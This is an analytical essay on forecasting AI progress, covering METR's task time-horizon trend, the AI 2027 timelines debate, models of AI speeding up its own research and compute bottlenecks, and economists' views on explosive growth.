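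Armstrong and Sotala tested this on a database of 95 predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them, and 12 of those dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected death. They concluded that the law was false. If forecasts were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17 percent would fall in that ten-year band, so 22 percent is little evidence of clustering.

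The study tested a strict version of the claim. Many people suspect only that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes, and a forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years would do that even without wishful thinking. A better test would be whether forecasters predict shorter waits as they get older, as they should if they want to live to see the event. Good did the opposite, expecting AI in 16 years when he was 45 and in 24 years when he was 53. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and would be 97 in 2045, so he would have to live unusually long to see his later date. He expects medicine to make that possible.

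The same data show another pattern more clearly, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that such a date is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off for anyone to refute during their career. Good's forecasts of 20, 16 and 24 years all fall in this range. So does Vinge's, since Armstrong's midpoint rule turns his window into 2017, 24 years ahead.

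Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical forecasts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction as a record of who was an expert, so Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. The mistake does not affect the lifespan test. In Armstrong's corrected breakdown, 54 percent of predictions by researchers working on general AI and 47 percent of those by futurists fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. Another 23 percent of the other AI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead.

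## Trend lines in the length of tasks AI can do

Kurzweil inferred machine ability from the price of computation. Since March 2025 forecasters have also had a trend line based on the tasks AI can do. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people need for those tasks and plots that length over time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

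### From timed tasks to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Assemble tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first set had 170.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where there are no usable times, rely on an expert's estimate.
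3. Give each AI system the same instructions, plus tools, and run it about six times on every task.
4. Fit a curve to the chance of success against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the system's time horizon.
5. Plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the leading systems, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic function, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer and assumes nothing about growth over time. If p is the chance of success and t the task length,

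log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α reflects the system's ability and β how quickly longer tasks become harder for it. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.56. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by a little over 40 percent, and GPT-5 should complete about 36 percent of tasks that take a person four and a half hours.

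METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI can work alone. The human times come from professionals who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

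### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. They calculated that if the trend held and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month within five years.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and retested 14 of the 33 systems. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times, with 95 percent ranges where METR reported them. The last column gives the growth that the new figures imply.

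| Systems released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 row still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again. The yearly growth changes almost fivefold depending on where the trend starts, and the data don't determine the right starting point. The revision alone also steepened the recent trend, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, though the systems had not changed. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

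The test has too few long tasks to measure the newest systems precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, reached "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR now marks every figure above 16 hours as unreliable.

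### If each doubling takes 10 percent less time

In the March 2025 paper, METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits for systems released since 2019, and the exponential fitted much better. The comparison does not cover the fast growth of the following year.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The timelines forecast behind it extended METR's trend and gave a little under 50 percent probability to each doubling of task length taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

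If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

which is ten times the first doubling. Counted from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028.

| Doublings | Growth | Months if each takes 4 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 20 | 16 |
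| 10 | 1,024-fold | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | a million-fold | 80 | 35 |
| 30 | a billion-fold | 120 | 38 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 40 |

This is hyperbolic growth, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with k of about 6.6, because the time left before t₀ shrinks by a tenth with each doubling.

The horizon becomes infinite after 80 months if each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last, but after 27 months if each takes 15 percent less. The shrinkage is hard to estimate from early data. After four doublings, a 10 percent shrinkage puts the trend only about two months ahead of steady doubling, while individual horizon estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, or about four months of growth.

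In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. One of its main objections was that the forecasters had given little justification for the accelerating curve, which reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. For example, the curve reaches a working month (167 hours) after 25 months if it starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, 32 months if it starts from 15 seconds, and 37 months if it starts from 15 thousandths of a second. An AI with a horizon 60,000 times shorter would therefore be only a year behind, compared with more than five years under steady four-month doubling.

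Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms, including that the model contained errors. He kept the accelerating curve, citing the faster doubling in recent data. He also argued that the jump from month-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than the jump from one day to a week, and that an AI able to match people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon by definition.

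The last argument is a good one, and it doesn't apply to the doomsday equation, because a time horizon can be infinite while a population cannot. An infinite horizon only means that there is no task length at which the AI fails more than half the time. If AI ever reaches that point, its horizon must at some stage have grown faster than any exponential. This doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that 10 percent, which the forecasters chose by judgement, is the right figure.

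### The S-curve fitted in February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve's inflection point had already passed. It also proposed a model with separate terms for basic abilities and reasoning, each improving at its own rate. Separating the two is plausible because companies began training models heavily to reason step by step only in 2024. A one-time gain from a new training method could speed up the trend for a few years and then run out, much as Yule thought a population might pass from one logistic cycle into another.

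METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because fitting one to only the early part of the curve gives very different ceilings after small changes in the data. The concern about unstable ceilings is sound, as fits to American census data showed. The lack of slowing so far rules out a past inflection, but one could still come next year.

### Checking the curves against later systems

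The next table starts three curves at the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest system in METR's original study, and compares them with later measurements. Horizons are in hours. The estimates through Opus 4.5 come from METR's revised tasks.

| System | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months, then 10% less each time | Measured (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
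| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 9.0 | about 12 (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 | at least 16 (8.5–55) |

The seven-month trend was too slow, and its predictions fall below the range for every later system in the table. For Mythos Preview, the prediction would still fall below the range even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were at the top of its range. Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend also guessed low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

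Both faster curves stay inside every range, and the accelerating one is the closer of the two each time. That is weak evidence of acceleration, because a plain exponential that doubles every three and a half months does equally well. It gives 2.9, 5.9, 9.5 and 14.1 hours for the four later systems. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Either a steadily shrinking doubling time or a single switch to a faster rate around 2024 would produce that sequence.

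The curves have since diverged. For early December 2026, the seven-month line gives a task length of about 8 hours, the four-month line 40 hours, and the accelerating curve about 150 hours. The revised set of 228 tasks cannot distinguish between the last two because, according to METR (2026), it contains no task longer than 30 hours.

The S-curve did worst of the three shapes. It levels off at twice the height of its inflection point. The longest horizon in METR's January 2026 table was 320 minutes, so if the curve describes the horizon itself and had passed its inflection by then, its ceiling is at most 10 hours 40 minutes. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both exceeded that within months. Each of their ranges extends below the ceiling, so neither measurement alone refutes the fit, but together they make it unlikely. Like Pearl's ceiling and Huebner's limit, this one came from a curve whose shape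 the data did not yet determine.

*AI 2027*'s own published trend line also proved too high at its first check. It put the horizon at 80 percent success at 4 hours by the end of 2025. When METR measured GPT-5's at 25 minutes that August, a commenter in tdo's thread called the result strong evidence against the accelerating model. On the original tasks, the 50 percent horizon then roughly doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. If the 80 percent horizon had grown at the same rate, it would have been a little under an hour at the end of the year. Another commenter found that progress on a coding benchmark was also behind *AI 2027*, which predicted a score of 85 percent by the end of August, when the best system had about 75.

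The line on the forecast's graph was much steeper than its own rule implied. The best 80 percent horizon before GPT-5 was 20 minutes, first reached in April 2025. Rising from there to 4 hours by December, as the line does, takes 3.6 doublings, while the 10 percent rule gives about 2.3. Titotal had already complained that the graph did not match the model, and Lifland accepted the point. The 50 percent data since March 2025 are therefore compatible with the rule but not with the graph.

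The forecasters have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In December 2025 they replaced the model and pushed back the full automation of coding by several years. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

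Their reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate is about AI speeding up AI research, so it does not show that the horizon curve was right. The forecast for 2027 can at least be tested, since it names an event and a date, although the phrase "would rather" leaves room for dispute.

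### Tasks that a program can score

METR measures the time horizon on tasks with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. It warns that most jobs are not like this, and that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running a test.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the systems scored philosophical arguments less well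 than people did. Performance on evaluation design had still risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". This scale has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether the improvement is exponential.

A day later Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the curves with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. Because METR had not measured the newest systems, he converted scores on another index into horizons. He estimated that the best system on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts required.

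The gap is so large that it probably reflects differences in measurement as well as ability. Naam's article lists the main objections, including that the index may be a poor basis for conversion and that some tasks staff gave to AI may have been impossible. Impossible tasks lower the success rate at every length, which can reduce an 80 percent horizon to minutes. The slower growth is a more serious challenge, since a constant share of impossible tasks would affect June and October alike. But the data cover only four months at one company, and METR had more data when it first drew its trend.

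Naam's ratios also allow a check on *AI 2027* that does not depend on the internal data. The original scenario's line is 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's, while the converted horizons for the same systems are 33 and 41 times those figures. So the scenario's line was still about three times too high, even by a conversion Naam considers too generous to AI.

### Weak points shared with the historical curves

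METR's trend depends on which tasks it includes, much as Panov's and Modis's depended on which events they listed. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, argues that accuracy on HCAST, one of the three task collections, is enough to predict the straight-line trend. If so, a company whose training happened to suit a few dozen tasks could move the curve. METR also has to add longer tasks to keep measuring AI as it improves, and the January revision showed that such changes can alter the slope.

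There are also few data points. METR re-estimated only 14 systems with the revised tasks, 11 of which counted as the best available when they came out. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the top of the scale relies mostly on guesses about how long the tasks would take. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to working weeks and years, follows METR's rule and leaves out systems whose horizon exceeds 16 hours. That is reasonable for accuracy, but it discards the observations that would best show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down. The error bands around its projected dates reflect differences between systems but not the choice of tasks.

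Doubling the length of a task may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about an hour, so some of the fast growth between 2023 and early 2025 may have come from crossing this easier range. That cannot explain the growth from one hour to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and they point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

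Other objections to the historical curves don't apply to METR's curve. It avoids the crowding of recent events that shaped Kurzweil's chart, because it doesn't depend on what people remember. METR could run GPT-4 again in 2026 on the same tasks as its successors. Each system has a release date, and METR publishes its data and procedure, so anyone can refit the curve. New measurements test it within months instead of decades.

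The refits so far have moved the level of the curve much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons shifted by a factor of up to 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. One untested possibility is that METR's contractors on the harder tasks were better than those on the easier ones. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

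## Models in which AI speeds up its own research

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded, without using data about the past, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Most current arguments for an AI takeoff rely on this loop.

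The loop alone does not guarantee an explosion. Each machine could design a better successor but take longer to do so than its predecessor did, because designers find the easy improvements first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and add that the loop can stall when one of its inputs runs short. Whether progress speeds up or dies out depends on how large these effects are, which economists and forecasters have been trying to measure.

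### More researchers against harder problems

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A halves the computation a given result requires, and let R be research effort. Then

dA/dt = cR^λ A^(1−β),

where c sets the speed. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, its percentage gains shrink.

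AI enters through R. Suppose AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. Each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c′A^(1+λ−β).

The percentage growth rate is now c′A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually express this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

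The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles whenever total research to date doubles. For software to double, total research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Each doubling also gives twice as many AI researchers to share the work of the next. If they do not get in each other's way (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

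That factor is 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 1.19 for r = 0.8. The table starts with a 30-day doubling, the speed that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses to illustrate the moment when AI can do all AI research. It holds the number of chips fixed.

| Doubling | Software compared with the start | Days it takes, r = 1.2 | Total days, r = 1.2 | Days it takes, r = 0.8 | Total days, r = 0.8 |
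|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 27 | 57 | 36 | 66 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 24 | 81 | 42 | 108 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 19 | 121 | 60 | 219 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 11 | 188 | 143 | 738 |
| 20 | a million-fold | 3 | 248 | 807 | 4,915 |

With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 275 days. The curve is a hyperbola, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k with k = 6, and each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before, close to the 10 percent that *AI 2027* chose by judgement. A value of r below 1 rules out runaway growth but still allows a sudden burst. With r at 0.8, growth slows over time, but software improves about 120-fold in the first year and a further 8-fold in the second.

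The prediction of infinite capability depends on treating improvement as continuous, but real AI developers work in rounds of designing, training and testing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If no round can take less than a week, capability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. It can still grow faster than any exponential, which Ord considers the default form of an explosion, so the argument for a takeoff depends very little on a singularity date.

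Ord also points out that in these models AI becomes cheaper to run, so there are more copies of it, but it gets no smarter. He calls this a labour explosion. Smarter AI might speed up research more than extra copies would, but nobody has a good measure of how much.

### Estimates that fall on both sides of 1

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, did this for several fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Forethought reports central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. The estimates for image recognition range from 0.8 to 2.4.

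Forethought raised these figures by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gave a best guess for r of 1 to 4. It then lowered the guess to 0.5 to 2, because past software improved while computing power was also growing, and the argument depends on the value of r when the number of chips is fixed. All of these adjustments are judgements, and the final range still includes the threshold.

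In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried two measures of research effort for language models, the case that matters most. Counting published papers in the field gave a central estimate above 1. But this count leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from image recognition.

Their other measure combines OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, and its spending on compute (computing power), which grew about 3.7-fold. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, and dividing the logarithm of that growth rate by the logarithm of the growth rate of effort gives an r of about 0.95. With the number of chips fixed, AI can multiply only the labour,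 which has a weight of one third. They therefore divided all their estimates by three, which put them all below 1.

The software growth rate in this calculation is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, puts it at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The next table shows the results of Ho and Whitfill's calculation for those values.

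| Yearly improvement in software | r if AI labour can replace compute | r if compute keeps its two-thirds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

This input alone is uncertain enough to put r well below or well above the threshold. The choice of column matters just as much.

### Is computing power a bottleneck?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. A larger AI workforce keeps speeding up research if more thinking can replace experiments, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, the number of chips soon limits progress. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can replace one input with another. It is above 1 when replacement is easy and below 1 when firms need both inputs.

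Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. Counting such experiments instead of raw compute gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

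An elasticity of 2.58 makes an explosion on a fixed supply of chips plausible. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion would require that software progress could accelerate even with a fixed human team, which Whitfill and Wu think unlikely. They cannot tell from their data which elasticity is right. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the result only if it varied over the decade.

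A compute bottleneck limits the speed-up but does not prevent it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula for combining compute and research labour, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. This cap is very sensitive to the elasticity. If compute and labour start with equal weights, the same formula gives a cap of about 4-fold for an elasticity of 0.67 and about 1,000-fold for 0.91. No one has measured the elasticity precisely enough to choose among these values.

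Epoch AI raises a different problem, which affects the estimates of r. Some software improvements help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer needed 6 times less compute than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolated to the largest runs, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations. Much of the software progress that seems to come from new discoveries may therefore come from applying a few old ones at greater scale. Those gains would run out if the number of chips stayed fixed.

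Better training data may also have been a large source of past gains, and AI might be able to produce more of it without extra chips. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho leans against an explosion but still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

### Measured speed-ups in 2025 and 2026

Direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research has grown quickly, but most of it measures something narrower. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main results.

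| Evidence | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled study of experienced open-source programmers | early 2025 | AI slowed them down |
| METR survey of technical workers, by their own estimates | early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic staff, by their own estimates | April 2026 | about 4 times as productive |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times as many |
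| Research decisions, Claude against human researchers | 2025 to April 2026 | Claude better in 64 percent of cases, up from 50 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people who estimate their own productivity may well overestimate how much their tools help. METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate is more relevant because it concerns progress itself. But the doubling could be a one-time gain from adding AI labour, which would happen even if r were 0.5.

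Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each improvement in AI must add to research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. The loop then sustains itself only if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

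The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9 percent to their productivity. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required a ninefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself.

That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's essay estimates, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough. However, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort by less than fourfold. If labour has a weight of one third, effort rises only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent a point, which is below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. The evidence up to mid-2026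 therefore supports them, though newer models could change the answer, since each recent generation has helped researchers more than the last.

Better measurements would have to come from the AI companies, because nobody outside them knows how much of their research spending goes to running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that governments make insight into this automation their first priority.

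### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence and questions what would happen afterwards. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth at this speed would be extraordinary.
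2. Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
3. One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a computation can run faster and one tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster.
4. Chips face physical limits, and factories and power supplies take time to build.
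5. Ability grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers supports his claim that smarter designers produce proportionately smarter machines with a single example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates the speed of AI progress as the effort applied to AI divided by its resistance to improvement. In one of his examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance show that some quick gains are likely, but not that they would continue.

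Of the five reasons, the claim that ideas get harder to find has the clearest answer. Thorstad notes that several models already include diminishing returns, and the model above does so through β. Acceleration depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, as his own example of chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, had to grow 18-fold. That is about 4 doublings of effort for about 21 doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates of 5 to 7 for hardware. If chips had done the research needed to design the next chips, and factories had kept up, these returns would have been high enough for acceleration.

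Returns differ greatly between fields. Thorstad also cites farming, where research spending in developed countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent.

The objection about chess ratings is harder to dismiss. It affects any argument that smarter AI will drive progress once extra copies stop helping, because such an argument needs each step up in ability to multiply research output by a constant factor. The nearest thing to a measurement of that factor is Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent per point. The objection does not affect the argument from the number of AI researchers, since software that runs on half the computation allows twice as many of them, whatever their rating.

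Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained growth is the hardest to meet. Even if r is above 1 today, it may not be after ten doublings. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, but sees no reason for the limit to lie just above human level. It argues that people are only the first species able to do science, and that training an AI system will probably use far more computation than a human brain does while growing up. These are reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly r would fall.

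How fast r fell would determine how much an explosion achieved. Suppose r started at 1.2 and lost 0.02 with every doubling. Acceleration would end after ten doublings, about seven months in, with software a thousand times more efficient. Thorstad could fairly say that this is not a singularity, since having a thousand times as many AI researchers would not make them a thousand times as intelligent, but it would still be a huge change in seven months.

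### From faster research to faster economic growth

Faster AI research would not automatically speed up the economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain in which people remain the weak links. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so on this reasoning even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

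Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, test the idea on American economic history. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation raises growth by moving work to machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), this accounts for about half of past growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's projections, AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

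Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent a year by then.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, to the loop among research fields. In their simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation advances fast enough. The two groups agree that weak links matter but again disagree about how fast machines will replace them, and records of past growth don't show how fast that will be.

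Trammell and Korinek's review of this literature concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

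Economic data show almost no effect of AI so far. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This fits the weak-links view, but it would also fit an acceleration confined to tasks like programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

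### What the failed historical forecasts count against

Some takeoff arguments do use the long-run record. Davidson's 2021 report treats thousands of years of rising growth rates as a reason to take another acceleration seriously, and Roodman's projection extends a curve fitted to past output. The failure of the 1960 population equation and the slow growth since 2019 are direct evidence against such projections. They are weaker evidence against Davidson, who doesn't rely on a single curve. He attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates, which broke a feedback that AI could restore.

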